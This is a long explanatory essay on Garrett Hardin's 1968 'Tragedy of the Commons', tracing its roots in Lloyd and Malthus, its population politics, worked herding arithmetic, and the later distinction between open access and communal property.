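# Garrett Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons": its origins, corrections and politics, and its use for AI races

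## What the 1968 essay argued and what prompted it

Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* is a six-page essay on human population growth that appeared in the journal *Science* on 13 December 1968. Hardin (1915–2003) was an American biologist who taught at the University of California, Santa Barbara. He argued that people who share a limited resource freely will ruin it, and that because the earth is also limited, parents must give up the freedom to decide how many children they have. The first half of that argument became one of the best-known ideas in the social sciences. Economists, lawyers and ecologists now use the phrase "tragedy of the commons" for depleted fisheries, crowded roads and dirty air, mostly without mentioning births. Hardin put his own subject, population, in the subtitle: "The population problem has no technical solution; it requires a fundamental extension in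 morality."

Hardin was working in a tradition that goes back to Thomas Malthus, the English economist who published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. Malthus held that population tends to grow geometrically (1, 2, 4, 8) while the food supply can grow only arithmetically (1, 2, 3, 4), so population eventually outgrows the food supply. Banner (2018), in *The Banality of the Commons*, a history of arguments against common ownership, explains that for a Malthusian, better farming only postpones famine or war, because extra food supports extra people until they reach the new limit.

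A common, in the English sense, is land that a defined group has rights to use together, for instance to graze animals or gather firewood. A resource is open access if anyone may use it, with no rule on who enters or how much they take. Enclosure converted land under common rights into separate private holdings, in England often by Act of Parliament. Banner notes that during the long quarrel over enclosure, defenders of the commons protested that established norms regulated use of the land and that the poor depended on it. Hardin wrote "commons" where he meant open access, which Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Retrospectives*, count as one of his two basic conceptual mistakes.

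### The argument in order

The essay opens with nuclear weapons, quoting the conclusion of a *Scientific American* article, *National Security and the Nuclear-Test Ban* (Wiesner and York, 1964), that "this dilemma has no technical solution." The dilemma was that the arms race was making both superpowers stronger but less safe. Jerome Wiesner had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and Herbert York had been the Pentagon's chief scientist. They estimated that a Soviet attack would have caused millions of American casualties in the early 1950s, tens of millions in the later 1950s, and about 100 million in 1964, although American military power had grown throughout. They saw no way out through defensive technology, because work on anti-missile systems was the best way to get the other side's engineers to invent decoys that defeat them.

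Hardin leaves out Wiesner and York's remedy, which comes in the next paragraph of the CIA's file copy of *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* (1964). They describe the partial test ban as a first step and are optimistic that a comprehensive ban with inspection could follow, and that the trust this built might lead to actual disarmament. The omission doesn't make Hardin's use of them wrong, since he claims only that some problems lack a *technical* solution, and a treaty isn't one. But an agreement that two governments negotiate and inspect is much milder than what he later proposes for parents.

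Hardin uses the arms race to introduce a category of problems that have no technical solution. He defines a technical solution as one that requires a change only in the techniques of the natural sciences and little or no change in people's values. His toy example is tick-tack-toe, where no technique wins against an opponent who plays perfectly, so anyone determined to win has to abandon the game in some sense, say by drugging the other player. He puts population in the same category, and argues that people who hope to farm the seas or breed better wheat are looking for a technique that will spare them a change in morals.

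His reason is that the world is finite. If population keeps growing, each person's share of the world's goods must shrink, so nobody can maximise both the number of people and the goods per person. Hardin's example is energy. A human body needs about 1,600 kilocalories a day to stay alive, and everything else a person does, from work to music, takes more. The largest possible population would have energy only for survival, so the best population must be smaller. Hardin introduces the pasture to argue that a society can't reach that smaller population by leaving the matter to couples and trusting Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that people who pursue their own gain also serve the public's.

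"Picture a pasture open to all," Hardin writes. For centuries, war, poaching and disease may keep the numbers of men and cattle below the land's carrying capacity, the largest number it can support without deteriorating. Once society becomes stable, each herdsman reasons that he will get the whole gain from one more animal, while all the herdsmen will share the damage from overgrazing. So he keeps adding animals, and so does everyone else. By Banner's count, the pasture example takes up only five short paragraphs.

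Hardin's examples include ranchers who lease federal land in the American West and press the authorities to let them graze more cattle, nations that defend their fishing by appealing to the freedom of the seas, and visitors who wear down Yosemite. He lists several remedies for the national parks, including selling them to private owners and rationing entry by auction, merit, lottery or queue. He finds all of them objectionable but insists that people must choose.

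Hardin treats pollution as the same problem in reverse, with people putting sewage, chemicals, heat and fumes into the commons rather than taking something out. A factory owner's share of the harm from untreated waste is smaller than the cost of treating it, so he gains by polluting, just as the herdsman gains by adding another animal. Private property helps less here because nobody can readily fence air or flowing water, so Hardin turns to coercive laws and taxes. He also ties pollution to population, since waste that did little harm when a lone frontiersman dumped it does a great deal in a crowded valley. He concludes that the morality of an act depends on the state of the system in which someone performs it.

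Hardin turns to births only after this. If the children of improvident parents starved, he says, the public would have no interest in how many children anyone had, but a welfare state spreads the cost. In his view, appeals to conscience will not work, because the people who heed them will leave fewer descendants than the people who don't. He instead proposes "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", by which he means binding restrictions, like taxes, that a majority of the people affected accept. The last page describes history as a series of commons that societies have had to close as their numbers grew. They closed the commons in food gathering first, by enclosing farmland, and then the commons in waste disposal. Hardin wants breeding to be next, but he never says what the law on births should be, and the essay proposes no quota or penalty.

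### The population debate of 1967 and 1968

Hardin first gave the argument as an address to fellow scientists in Utah on 25 June 1968. Locher's *Cold War Pastures* (2013), which draws on Hardin's private papers and interviews, reports that Hardin then rewrote the talk for *Science* and cut it by half. The cuts may explain some of the jumps in the essay's argument, whose thread Locher finds "fairly unstructured". Before the essay, Hardin had studied the growth of populations of microorganisms for his doctorate, had supported eugenics in print since 1950, and had become known as a campaigner through a controversial speech on birth control in 1963.

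Many people besides Hardin were worried about population growth. According to the National Academies' *World Population Problems*, a report from the 1960s, the world's population was just over three billion and growing by about two per cent a year. At that rate it would double every 35 years, whereas the doubling before the middle of the seventeenth century had taken about 1,700 years. Then famine struck the Indian state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967, and the United States shipped massive amounts of food. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist still unknown to the general public, began publishing articles on overpopulation in December 1967. The head of the Sierra Club, the largest American conservation organisation, asked him to write a book, and *The Population Bomb* came out in 1968 and sold millions of copies. Locher points out that Ehrlich, too, compared the struggle to feed humanity to an armed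 conflict.

Hardin's closest predecessor was *Population Policy*, by the sociologist Kingsley Davis, which appeared in *Science* in November 1967. Davis criticised the family-planning programmes that more than thirty governments were running or preparing, which supplied contraceptives so that couples could have the number of children they wanted. He objected that couples do not plan the size of a nation's population any more than they plan its national income, and that nothing guarantees millions of private decisions will add up to a tolerable total. He noted that populations in the industrial countries, where contraception had long been familiar, were on course to double in just over fifty years. South Korea hoped to cut its growth to 1.2 per cent a year, but even at that rate its already dense population would double in sixty years.

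This is close to Hardin's argument without the pasture example. The example adds a reason to expect the total to be too high and not merely wrong, because parents pass part of the burden of each child on to everyone else. The two men also leaned towards different remedies. Locher describes Davis as a defender of coercive measures, and Davis had little patience with a movement that ruled out compulsion, but much of his article concerns the social and economic rewards that make people want large families. Readers were already arguing about Davis's article when Hardin joined in. One letter in *Obstacles to Population Control* (Jaffe, Sweezy and Davis, 1968), among the replies that *Science* printed in February 1968, calls the article excellent and complains only that it understates how little research on other policies anyone would support.

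Davis and Hardin were both arguing against the United Nations in particular. In December 1966 its Secretary-General, U Thant, issued a statement by twelve heads of state, which Davis quotes, calling the choice of how many children to have and when "a basic human right". By late 1967 about thirty nations had endorsed a stronger wording, under which decisions on family size rest irrevocably with the family. A UN conference in Tehran affirmed the right again in May 1968, a month before the Utah address. Hardin denied outright that the right exists, and compared his discomfort to that of a resident of Salem who denied the existence of witches. The sentence he attacked was a later interpretation of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has no clause on family size, though Frischmann and colleagues describe the Declaration itself as his target.

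*Global Commons*, a legal history, pairs Hardin's address with a 1967 speech in which the diplomat Arvid Pardo presented the idea of the "common heritage of mankind" to the UN General Assembly. Both men were responding to decolonisation and to fears about who would control the world's resources. According to the history, the address and the speech both had "parochial, illiberal and even imperial dimensions".

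### How readers kept the pasture and dropped the population

The essay found readers immediately. According to Distillations' *A Tragedy with No End* (2024), *Science* issued hundreds of reprints that sold out within weeks, and the essay has since appeared in more than a hundred anthologies. Locher found eighteen academic articles citing it in the first year after publication, and 4,320 by August 2012. The later count is now well out of date and covers only scientific articles in English, not books. In May 1969 the *Washington Post* ran a shortened version under the headline "How Freedom in a Commons Brings Tragedy", which left out population.

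Within about six years of the essay's publication, at least one influential teacher of property law had set aside its main thesis, which was about overpopulation. In 1975 Bruce Ackerman included the essay in a collection for students, *Economic Foundations of Property Law*. In his introduction, written in 1974, he asked why the law should let one person exclude others from a resource when it could simply declare that everyone owns everything in common. Banner, who read the essay in that collection as a law student in 1986, later went back to the introduction and found nothing in it about overpopulation. His class had learned from the essay that private property is better than an unmanaged commons, and had never discussed population control.

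Banner gives two reasons for the change. Fear of a Malthusian crisis faded after the mid-1970s while concern for the environment kept growing, and the pasture example also applies to fish or forests, whether or not anyone worries about the birth rate. He also attributes the essay's success to its simple arithmetic and catchy title. Locher adds that the cattle implicitly stand for the herdsmen's children as well as their animals. A reader who misses this second meaning still has a complete argument about grazing.

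Economists were slower to take up Hardin's essay, and Frischmann and colleagues know of none who paid much attention to its case for limiting births. Economists who cited Hardin in the 1970s mostly borrowed the phrase "tragedy of the commons" for a problem they already knew from their own work on fisheries and property rights.

The essay also had readers outside law and economics. Locher shows that writers around the Club of Rome, the group behind the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*, kept the essay's Malthusian argument and used it to link ecological damage to overpopulation. In France, the left-wing journalist André Gorz did the same in 1974, when he called for new campaigns to lower birth rates in poor countries, provided the West also supported their development and political emancipation.

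The "new resource economists", an American school of the 1970s and after that wanted to privatise natural resources, left out the most of Hardin's argument. Hardin had named two ways to close a commons, private property and government control. According to Locher, these economists knew this but recommended only private property. Hardin had praised the New Deal's soil-conservation programme in his 1950 biology textbook, and he continued to defend public conservation policy afterwards.

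## The herdsman's calculation, from Lloyd in 1833 to Hardin in 1968

The pasture example, which has outlasted the rest of Hardin's argument, was 135 years old when he used it. He credited it to William Forster Lloyd, who lectured on population at Oxford in 1832 and published *Two Lectures on the Checks to Population* in 1833. Hardin had reprinted Lloyd in a 1964 anthology, but his essay introduces Lloyd only as a "mathematical amateur". Banner finds this uncharitable, since Lloyd was a professor of political economy and one of the earliest economists to identify marginal utility, the benefit a person gets from one more unit of a good. Lloyd's version of the argument is longer than Hardin's and in several places more careful.

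### Lloyd's argument in his own order

Lloyd wanted to repair a weak point in Malthus's argument. If population growth ends in hunger, sensible people ought to see it coming and have fewer children. Malthus granted that some people do, and he counted their foresight as a "preventive check" on growth. But before reliable contraception, fewer children meant less sex, and he didn't believe enough people would abstain. He therefore blamed overpopulation on people whose passions overcame their reason. Lloyd thought people with perfect self-control would have just as many children.

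Before turning to cattle, Lloyd considers two people who agree to work jointly and share the proceeds. If one works harder, half of the extra product goes to his partner, and if he slacks, his partner bears half the loss. Each therefore has half the motive to work that he would have on his own. As Lloyd adds more partners, the motive shrinks in proportion, until in "a multitude" it has no force.

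Lloyd next imagines two people with a common purse that either can spend from freely. A man who takes out a guinea loses only half a guinea of his own, so he spends it as readily as he would spend half a guinea if the money were all his. With enough partners, he has no motive to economise at all. Lloyd applies the same division here to what people take out of a common stock as he did earlier to what they put in.

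Lloyd then turns from the purse to children, and suggests that parents behave as though society fed their children "at public tables". With few exceptions, families in 1832 fed their own children, so he didn't mean this literally. Banner explains the remark through the labour market. There is work for only so many labourers, and those who find none go hungry. Nobody can tell before a birth which children will go without work, and any particular child will probably find it. Lloyd adds that labourers have no fixed order of succession and no permanent hold on a job, so a newcomer can always hope to find a place. Parents who have another child slightly worsen the prospects of everyone else's children, and their own family bears only a small part of that harm.

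Lloyd brings in the cattle only at this point. A man who adds animals to his own field feeds them at the expense of those he already keeps there. If he adds them to a common, they take food from everyone's cattle, and his own lose only a small part of it. Lloyd uses this to answer his own question, quoted by the online economics library Econlib, of why the cattle on a common are "so puny and stunted". He then says that the field of employment is also a common, free to the born and the unborn. A child gets a share of it by having a pair of hands, just as a calf gets a share of the pasture by having teeth. He concludes that both commons "must be constantly stocked to the point of saturation".

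Historians disagree about how much the cattle matter to Lloyd's argument. Locher thinks Lloyd used them to join the debate over enclosure, and Lloyd did favour private property. Wolloch (2018), in *Before the Tragedy of the Commons*, calls them only a simile in a discussion of child labour and the working class, and denies that Lloyd had a distinct and detailed theory like Hardin's. Wolloch seems right that Lloyd's main subject was always the labour market. His denial that Lloyd had a theory is less convincing, because Lloyd had already worked out the mechanism twice before he reached the pasture. This also weakens Hardin's answer to the readers he expected to call the tragedy a platitude. Hardin said people had recognised it only in special cases, which they had not generalised enough. Lloyd had extended it from work to spending, and then to births and grazing.

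The comparison between jobs and grass has a flaw. When an extra labourer pushes down wages, employers gain what the other labourers lose, and the extra labourer also produces something. When too many cattle wear out a field, no third party gains what the herdsmen lose. This flaw hardly matters for Lloyd's question, which was why labourers were poor, but it matters more for Hardin's claim that extra births make society as a whole worse off.

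The two men also drew different political conclusions. Lloyd wrote that the fault might lie with "the constitution of the society" rather than with individuals. According to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, he thought it foolhardy to preach moral restraint in such conditions, and he turned his argument against Adam Smith's invisible hand, as Hardin would later. But Lloyd supported the poor laws, England's system of public relief, which Wolloch notes set him apart from Malthus and the economist David Ricardo.

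Hardin blamed the welfare state for spreading the cost of children. Banner answers on Lloyd's behalf that things would be the same without a welfare state. Hardin's own premises support Lloyd here, because if the world's food is finite, a family that pays all its own bills still leaves less for everyone else.

### Whether Lloyd's people can see the harm coming

Locher reads Lloyd as describing a "structural unawareness". On this reading, a peasant who adds an animal to an overcrowded common doesn't realise that each of his other animals becomes slightly smaller, or notice the equally small effect when a neighbour adds one. Parents likewise feel life getting harder without recognising the cause. Locher considers this the main difference between Lloyd and Hardin, whose herdsman knows what he is doing. Banner, however, describes Lloyd's parents as rational people who can see the crisis ahead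 and have children anyway.

Lloyd's own words support Banner. He says that the reasoning faculty is "in full force" and that "each man can clearly foresee the consequences of his actions", yet people behave as if they had no such faculty. A few pages later he imagines a man who knows that the field of employment can contain no more workers, but who has no motive to act on this knowledge because he has no reason to expect that his own children will fail to get in.

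Locher's reading does have some basis in Lloyd's text. Lloyd says that in a multitude of joint workers each person's interest in extra effort becomes "so small as to elude perception", and he calls the effect of each withdrawal from a large shared purse "insensible". But in both passages only one person's share in the effect of one act goes unnoticed. Someone can fail to feel a thousandth of a loss and still know perfectly well what will happen if a thousand people do as he does. Lloyd's argument also works with just two partners, where each person's share is half a guinea and easy to notice. Imperceptibility only removes what remains of the motive for effort or restraint when the group is very large.

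If ignorance caused the overstocking, counting the cattle and publishing the figures could cure it. But if Banner is right, the figures would change nothing, because each owner would still gain by adding an animal. Hardin's herdsman works out his advantage "explicitly or implicitly, more or less consciously", which is not far from Lloyd's account.

### Earlier complaints about common property

Much of this predates Lloyd. Aristotle observed that what belongs to the greatest number gets the least care, and Thomas Aquinas wrote that people who hold something in common each leave the work to someone else. Both were complaining of neglect, as in Lloyd's example of the joint labourers. Complaints of overuse, as in his example of the common purse, are frequent in English farming literature of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

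Walter Blith, who wrote on the improvement of livestock, complained in 1652 that on "Unlimited Commons" every man puts on as many animals as he can get. He reckoned that a pasture worth £300 in common would be worth nearly £1,000 enclosed. He thought the overstockers gained little, because every four or five years a rot among the sheep wiped out whatever they had taken from their poorer neighbours. Richard Bradley made a similar complaint about forests in 1726, writing that people living nearby would destroy a young oak with twenty or thirty years' growth in it to save the expense of a little firewood or some trifling tool. By 1786 the physician Joseph Townsend treated the point as common knowledge, writing that "our commons, without stint, starve all our cattle". A stint is a fixed limit on how many animals each commoner, or holder of common rights, may graze, so Townsend meant only commons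 without one.

Most of the farming writers wanted enclosure, so their accounts of real pastures are doubtful, but they do show how familiar the idea was. They usually treat the person who overstocks as a villain. Blith calls him an "Oppressor" who eats out his poor neighbours, and in 1794 Arthur Young, a prolific writer on agriculture, blamed avarice and the wish to get rich at once. Lloyd's herdsmen are no greedier than anyone else, which makes his version more troubling, because replacing them would not help. Banner credits Lloyd with a different new idea, that overpopulation is itself a commons problem.

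Colonial writers used the efficiency argument too. John Locke, who had been secretary to the Board of Trade, estimated that an acre of enclosed and cultivated land yields ten times the provisions of an equally rich acre lying waste in common, and applied the comparison to America. In New Zealand, British officials complained that Maori who held land in common had no incentive to improve it, and in the 1860s the colonial government set up a Native Land Court to convert Maori rights into English titles. In the United States, the Dawes Act of 1887 authorised the same kind of conversion on much Native American land. Banner notes that governments also openly justified these schemes as a way to make it easier for settlers to buy the land.

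Wolloch disputes this long ancestry. He takes the "tragedy of the commons" to mean that population pressure permanently depletes resources, so people must limit their use of nature, and he finds almost no trace of that idea before the nineteenth century. Earlier economic writers worried that people were using nature too little. In 1621 the English merchant and writer Thomas Mun mocked the idea of keeping trees to look at, since they would only die and rot if nobody built ships from them. The French naturalist Buffon, who wrote on forest management, held that the total quantity of life never diminishes, however much people waste. Jacques Necker, who ran France's finances before the Revolution, objected to parks and ornamental gardens because they took land from farming. Most of these writers saw a growing population as a sign of progress.

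Banner and Wolloch mostly discuss different claims. The incentive to overuse a shared resource was an old theme, as Banner says, but the belief that humanity as a whole was running into natural limits was much newer. Blith and Young illustrate the difference, because they wanted enclosure to get more out of the land. Bradley fits Wolloch's account less easily, because he feared that the forests would have no timber in future, but even he proposed dividing them up so that they would be put to better use. Wolloch acknowledges that people were thinking about sustainable supplies of wood by the eighteenth century, though for particular places and for human use. Hardin's argument depends on both claims, since his pasture example uses the older one and his premise that the world is finite uses the newer one.

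### The economists Hardin did not cite

Twentieth-century economists had taken the subject much further before 1968. In 1920 the English economist Arthur Pigou gave the first systematic account of what economists now call externalities, the costs or benefits of an action that fall on people other than the one who takes it. In 1954 H. Scott Gordon's "The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource" explained mathematically why fisheries go to waste. Gordon used the term "common property", but he was describing open access.

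Gordon asked how many boats will fish a ground that anyone may enter. A boat owner deciding whether to go looks at the average catch per boat, because he can expect to land roughly that much. The fishery as a whole gains only if he adds more to the total catch than his trip costs. Suppose ten boats each land fish worth 200, a trip costs 100, and an eleventh boat would cut every boat's catch to 185. The eleventh owner comes, because he clears 85. But the total catch rises only from 2,000 to 2,035, so his trip costs 100 and adds just 35. Boats keep arriving until the average catch just covers the cost of a trip. Nobody then earns a surplus from the ground, although it may still hold plenty of fish.

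Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argued that large groups often fail to provide things all their members want, because each member gets only a small share of the benefit from his own contribution. Lloyd made a similar point about his multitude of joint labourers. Harold Demsetz's "Toward a Theory of Property Rights" (1967) used externalities to explain why individuals own some resources and groups hold others in common. Demsetz argued that people set up private rights when the harm they do one another becomes large enough to justify the trouble of dividing and policing the resource.

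Hardin cites none of these four economists. Banner remarks that if he knew of such work, he did not say so. Locher adds that Hardin never mentions the contributions of microeconomics, although since 1963 he had been drawing on game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Hardin (1977), in *Ethical Implications of Carrying Capacity*, later acknowledged passing references to the problem as far back as Aristotle, said that Lloyd "certainly saw it clearly", and dated a new concern with it to Gordon's article.

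Hardin also tried to explain why hardly anyone had taken notice until 1968. He thought the environmental movement had created an audience, and that earlier authors had stated the matter too quietly. He also suspected a taboo, though he conceded that nobody could really prove one. The taboo is the weakest of these explanations, because English writers had argued in print about overstocked commons for more than a century before Lloyd, and governments had reorganised land rights partly because of such arguments. The economist William Fischel has a simpler explanation for part of the essay's fame, which is that Hardin took a broader view of the commons than earlier economists had, writing mainly about population but also about environmental damage in general.

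### Plus one and a fraction of minus one

Hardin puts rough figures on the herdsman's reasoning. An extra animal gains its owner "nearly +1", while his share of the loss from overgrazing is "only a fraction of −1". The sum is always positive, so Hardin concludes that each man is "locked into a system that compels him to increase his herd without ...".

Letters make it easier to see what the sum establishes. Let an extra animal bring its owner a gain of *g*, and let it cost all *n* users of the pasture, the owner included, a total of *d*, which they bear equally. The owner adds the animal if *g* is greater than *d*/*n*. The group as a whole loses if *d* is greater than *g*. Harmful overuse happens when both are true, that is, when

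*d*/*n* < *g* < *d*.

Hardin's own figures don't meet this condition. He puts the gain from an extra animal at "nearly +1" and the total damage at 1. If the gain is rounded to 1 and there are ten herdsmen, the owner gains 1 and bears 0.1 of the damage, which leaves him 0.9 ahead. The other nine lose 0.1 each, or 0.9 in total, so the group breaks even. If all ten add an animal, each gains 1 and loses 1, so they all break even. Because the gain is slightly less than 1, the group does lose a little, but hardly enough to ruin it.

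A tragedy requires the total damage to exceed the owner's gain. Suppose an extra animal still brings its owner 1 but does 3 in damage, shared equally among the ten users. The owner is 0.7 ahead, the others lose 2.7, and the group is down by 2. If all ten add an animal, each of them is down by 2. If only two men share the pasture, each bears 1.5 of the damage from an extra animal, which is more than the 1 he would gain, so neither will add one.

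Hardin explained this better in his later entry for Econlib. He starts with a pasture at its carrying capacity and has the herdsman compare his private gain with his share of the common loss, which is to compare *g* with *d*/*n*. He doesn't state that the total loss exceeds the gain, but that is at least plausible when the pasture is already full.

### A pasture with numbers

Even with larger damage, "without limit" also requires *g* and *d* to stay the same however many animals are already grazing, which they can't on a real pasture. Each added animal finds less grass than the one before, so it is worth less, and the larger an owner's herd, the more of his own animals it harms.

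In a simple example, each animal on a pasture is worth 100 minus the total number of animals. Ten animals are worth 90 each, and sixty are worth 40 each. Keeping an animal uses up grass but costs no money. The herd's total value is highest at 50 animals, which are worth 50 each and 2,500 together, so a single owner would stop there.

If nine herders share the pasture with six animals each, the herd is 54, slightly above the best number, and each animal is worth 46. Each herder's six are worth 276. If one herder added a seventh, the herd would grow to 55 and the value of each animal would fall to 45. His seven would be worth 315, a gain of 39. The other eight herders own 48 animals, each of which would lose 1 in value, so they would lose 48 and the group as a whole would be worse off by 9.

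These figures fit the condition above. The seventh animal is worth 45, which is *g*. It lowers the value of each of the 54 animals already there by 1, so *d* is 54. The owner bears a ninth of that loss, or 6, because six of the animals are his. He gains 45 and loses 6, so he adds the animal. A common manager would count the full loss of 54 and would not add it.

The herd eventually stops growing. When the nine herders have ten animals each, the herd is 90, each animal is worth 10, and each man's animals are worth 100 in all. An eleventh animal would be worth 9 but would take 1 from the value of each of its owner's other ten, so he would lose by adding it. He would also lose by removing one, since nine animals worth 11 each come to 99. Every herder now has the number that suits him best, given what the others keep, but his animals are worth much less in all than the 276 they were worth when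 each herder had six. The same reasoning gives the size of the herd for other numbers of herders.

| Who uses the pasture | Total herd | Value of each animal | Value of the whole herd |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One owner, or a group acting as one | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Three independent herders | 75 | 25 | 1,875 |
| Nine independent herders | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| Anyone who wishes to enter | 100 | 0 | 0 |

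Three independent herders keep three-quarters of what the pasture could yield, and nine keep a little over a third. A fixed group can lose much of the yield, but complete loss requires unlimited entry. A newcomer has no other animals on the pasture whose value would fall, so he will bring one as long as it is worth anything, and others will follow until the hundredth animal is worth nothing. This is Gordon's result for a pasture where keeping an animal is free. If each animal cost its owner 20 a year in care, newcomers would stop when the herd reached 80. The pasture would still feed the animals, but each would be worth only what it cost, so nobody would earn anything from them.

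Lloyd's account holds up rather well. He wrote that the food eaten by extra cattle is a deduction from all the cattle "in proportion to their number", so a man with many animals on the common bears more of the harm than a man with few. The worked example uses the same rule, which eventually stops each herder from adding animals. Lloyd also wrote of "saturation", which implies a limit, whereas Hardin wrote "without limit".

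The example leaves out time by treating the pasture as if the grass grew back in full every year. Hardin stressed in 1977 that carrying capacity has to be judged over the long run, because deer that overgraze a range can strip the ground bare, and the eroded soil then supports fewer plants in later years. Suppose the nine herders' pasture would be ruined if the herd passed 80 animals. If they didn't know the threshold, they would destroy the pasture on the way to 90. If they did know it, each would have a strong selfish reason not to add the animal that crossed it, since he would lose his own animals along with everyone else's. So a fixed group can ruin a pasture, but not through the herdsman's calculation alone.

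### The prisoner's dilemma

Many later writers restated Hardin's pasture as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would gain if both cooperated. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison. If both confess, each gets five. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten. Confessing therefore spares a suspect one year if his partner stays silent and five years if his partner confesses. So both confess and serve five years each, though they would have served only one year each if both had stayed silent.

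The choice between six animals and seven has the same form. If the other eight herders keep six each, the ninth gets 276 by keeping six and 315 by keeping seven. If the others keep seven each, he gets 228 by keeping six and 259 by keeping seven. He does better with seven in both cases, and also when some of the others keep six and some seven. But when all nine keep seven, each gets 259, less than the 276 each would get if all kept six.

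When the herders may keep any number of animals they like, the best number for each man falls as the others add more. If his neighbours keep 48 animals between them, he does best with 26 of his own. If they keep 80, he does best with ten. The pasture as a whole is therefore not a true prisoner's dilemma, in which a selfish person's best choice is the same whatever the other party does.

The essay doesn't use the term, and its arithmetic is simpler than game theory. Locher traces Hardin's herdsman to Cold War game theory, with its calculating players locked in a merciless fight. Hardin knew that literature, and he belonged to a society for the study of general systems that the game theorist Anatol Rapoport had helped to found. But the herdsman in the essay never considers what the other herdsmen will do. He compares his own gain with his own share of a loss, as Lloyd's partner does when he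 takes a guinea from the common purse. He can harm the others without wishing to, because he leaves their losses out of the sum.

The dilemma also depends on what the herders can do besides choosing how many animals to graze. The suspects in the story sit in separate rooms and can't bind each other to silence, but nine herders who meet every week might agree on six animals each and fine anyone who brings more. In the worked example, a fine of 40 for each extra animal would deter them, because the seventh brings its owner only 39.

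## The pasture "open to all" and Hardin's later correction

Hardin's herdsmen never meet or fine anyone. He describes their pasture as "open to all", which assumes both that nobody can keep newcomers out and that no rule limits how many animals each man brings. In the example of the nine herders, they lose 1,600 of the 2,500 their pasture could yield from the lack of a limit alone, and newcomers would wipe out the rest.

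A group that could guard its pasture and agree on a limit on grazing would avoid the tragedy. Hardin's conclusion therefore depends more on the pasture being "open to all" than on anything he says about self-interest, and he gives no reason to think the pastures people actually shared were open to all.

### Open access and common property

The best-known early statement of this objection is *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*, by the agricultural economists Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975). Locher traces the objection to an article that Ciriacy-Wantrup published alone in 1971. The two men were criticizing economists in general, who liked to say that everybody's property is nobody's property, and they cited Hardin as a non-economist who held the same view.

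Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop answered that common property "is not 'everybody's property'". It belongs to a group of owners who have equal rights to use it, keep those rights even when they don't exercise them, and can exclude everyone else. Equal rights needn't mean equal amounts, so one owner may graze more animals than another. Nobody owns fish on the high seas until someone catches them, so they considered it a contradiction in terms to call such fish common property.

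One of Hardin's own examples shows how loosely he used the word "commons". He accused ranchers of pressing for more cattle on federal land, but they needed permits to graze there, and a permit depended partly on how much feed the rancher had at home. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop compare this system to the English stint. The ranchers' pressure may well have ruined the range, but the range had a manager, though a weak one, and Hardin's pasture has none.

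The distinction affects the remedy. If sharing causes the damage, the sharing has to stop, but if the cause is a lack of rules, the owners can make some and go on sharing. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop's best evidence for the second view comes from forests in western Germany and Switzerland. When timber became profitable, some villages divided their common forest into private woodlots and others kept it whole. The woodlots were generally too small for efficient forestry and deteriorated until governments stepped in. Many of the undivided forests became municipal forests, and some of these were among the best managed anywhere. The comparison would be stronger with figures, since the villages that divided their forests may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

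California's groundwater is a more recent case. Deep wells and powerful pumps let landowners drain a basin faster than rain refilled it. The courts treated everyone who pumped from a basin as having an equal right to it. They capped total pumping at what the basin could safely yield and divided that amount in proportion to past use. They usually exempted small household wells. The pumpers still shared the water, but they needed a court to set the limits.

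Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop also cite hunting and gathering societies, but less convincingly. They report that these groups kept within the limits of their resources partly because some members moved to new land when a group grew too large. This works only while new land is available, and Hardin had already allowed that a commons can be justified where few people live.

### Four kinds of ownership

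By 1990 researchers had collected many more cases. Feeny, Berkes, McCay and colleagues (1990) reviewed them in *The Tragedy of the Commons: Twenty-Two Years Later*, and began by separating the resource from the rules under which people hold it. They were interested in resources such as fisheries, forests and pastures, where keeping people out is costly and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. People can hold any of these in four ways:

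- **Open access:** nobody has defined rights, and anyone may take what they like.
- **Private property:** a person or company may exclude others and decides how to use the resource.
- **Communal property:** an identifiable community excludes outsiders and regulates its own members.
- **State property:** the government decides who may use the resource and how much they may take.

Feeny and colleagues asked how well each arrangement kept outsiders out and limited use by insiders. They counted a case as a success if the resource stayed usable for later generations. This is a modest standard, since a fishery can survive for centuries while the people fishing it waste much of their time and money.

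They agreed with Hardin that open access leads to overuse. Whalers depleted one stock after another in the open ocean, and hunters wiped out the passenger pigeon and nearly wiped out the bison. But open access had often replaced communal tenure. In sub-Saharan Africa, the Pacific islands and the salmon rivers of north-western America, overuse followed after colonial rule broke up the communities' own systems of tenure. Hardin described the opposite sequence, in which a commons that was open in the distant past gradually closed.

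The cases of communal ownership contradict Hardin. Indigenous communities around James Bay in northern Canada held their hunting and fishing lands in common. At least twice after the start of the nineteenth century, the system collapsed when outsiders moved in and recovered when the communities could exclude them again. Japanese villages protected their common meadows with guards and written rules that set a rising scale of fines. In some villages, people cut thatch together and then assigned the bundles to households at random, so nobody could gain by cutting more for himself, and everyone had a reason to do the work properly.

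Some of these systems were recent. At Alanya, on the Turkish coast, growing numbers of fishermen were quarrelling over the best places to fish. They agreed on a set of sites far enough apart that the boats wouldn't interfere with one another, drew lots for starting positions, and rotated so that everyone got a turn at the best sites. The system took about fifteen years to develop. In a village in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, farmers at the far end of a government canal hired men to distribute the water and paid them through a levy on irrigated land. Fields nearest the water had to wait until those further down had had enough. The leading landowners supported the scheme, partly because they had plots in both places.

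Private ownership had its own failures. Under the American law of capture, the oil beneath several people's land belonged to whoever pumped it out first, so each landowner drilled extra wells and pumped as fast as he could. The owners could have gained by running the pool as a unit, but in Texas and Oklahoma few managed to agree on terms. A sole owner may also make more money by destroying a resource. The Antarctic blue whale population can yield at most about 5 per cent a year. If the owner of all the whales could earn more than that elsewhere, he would profit by killing them all and investing the proceeds. Hardin gave a similar example in 1979. A redwood that costs a dollar to plant and is worth $14,000 after 2,000 years earns less than half a per cent a year, so no investor would plant one.

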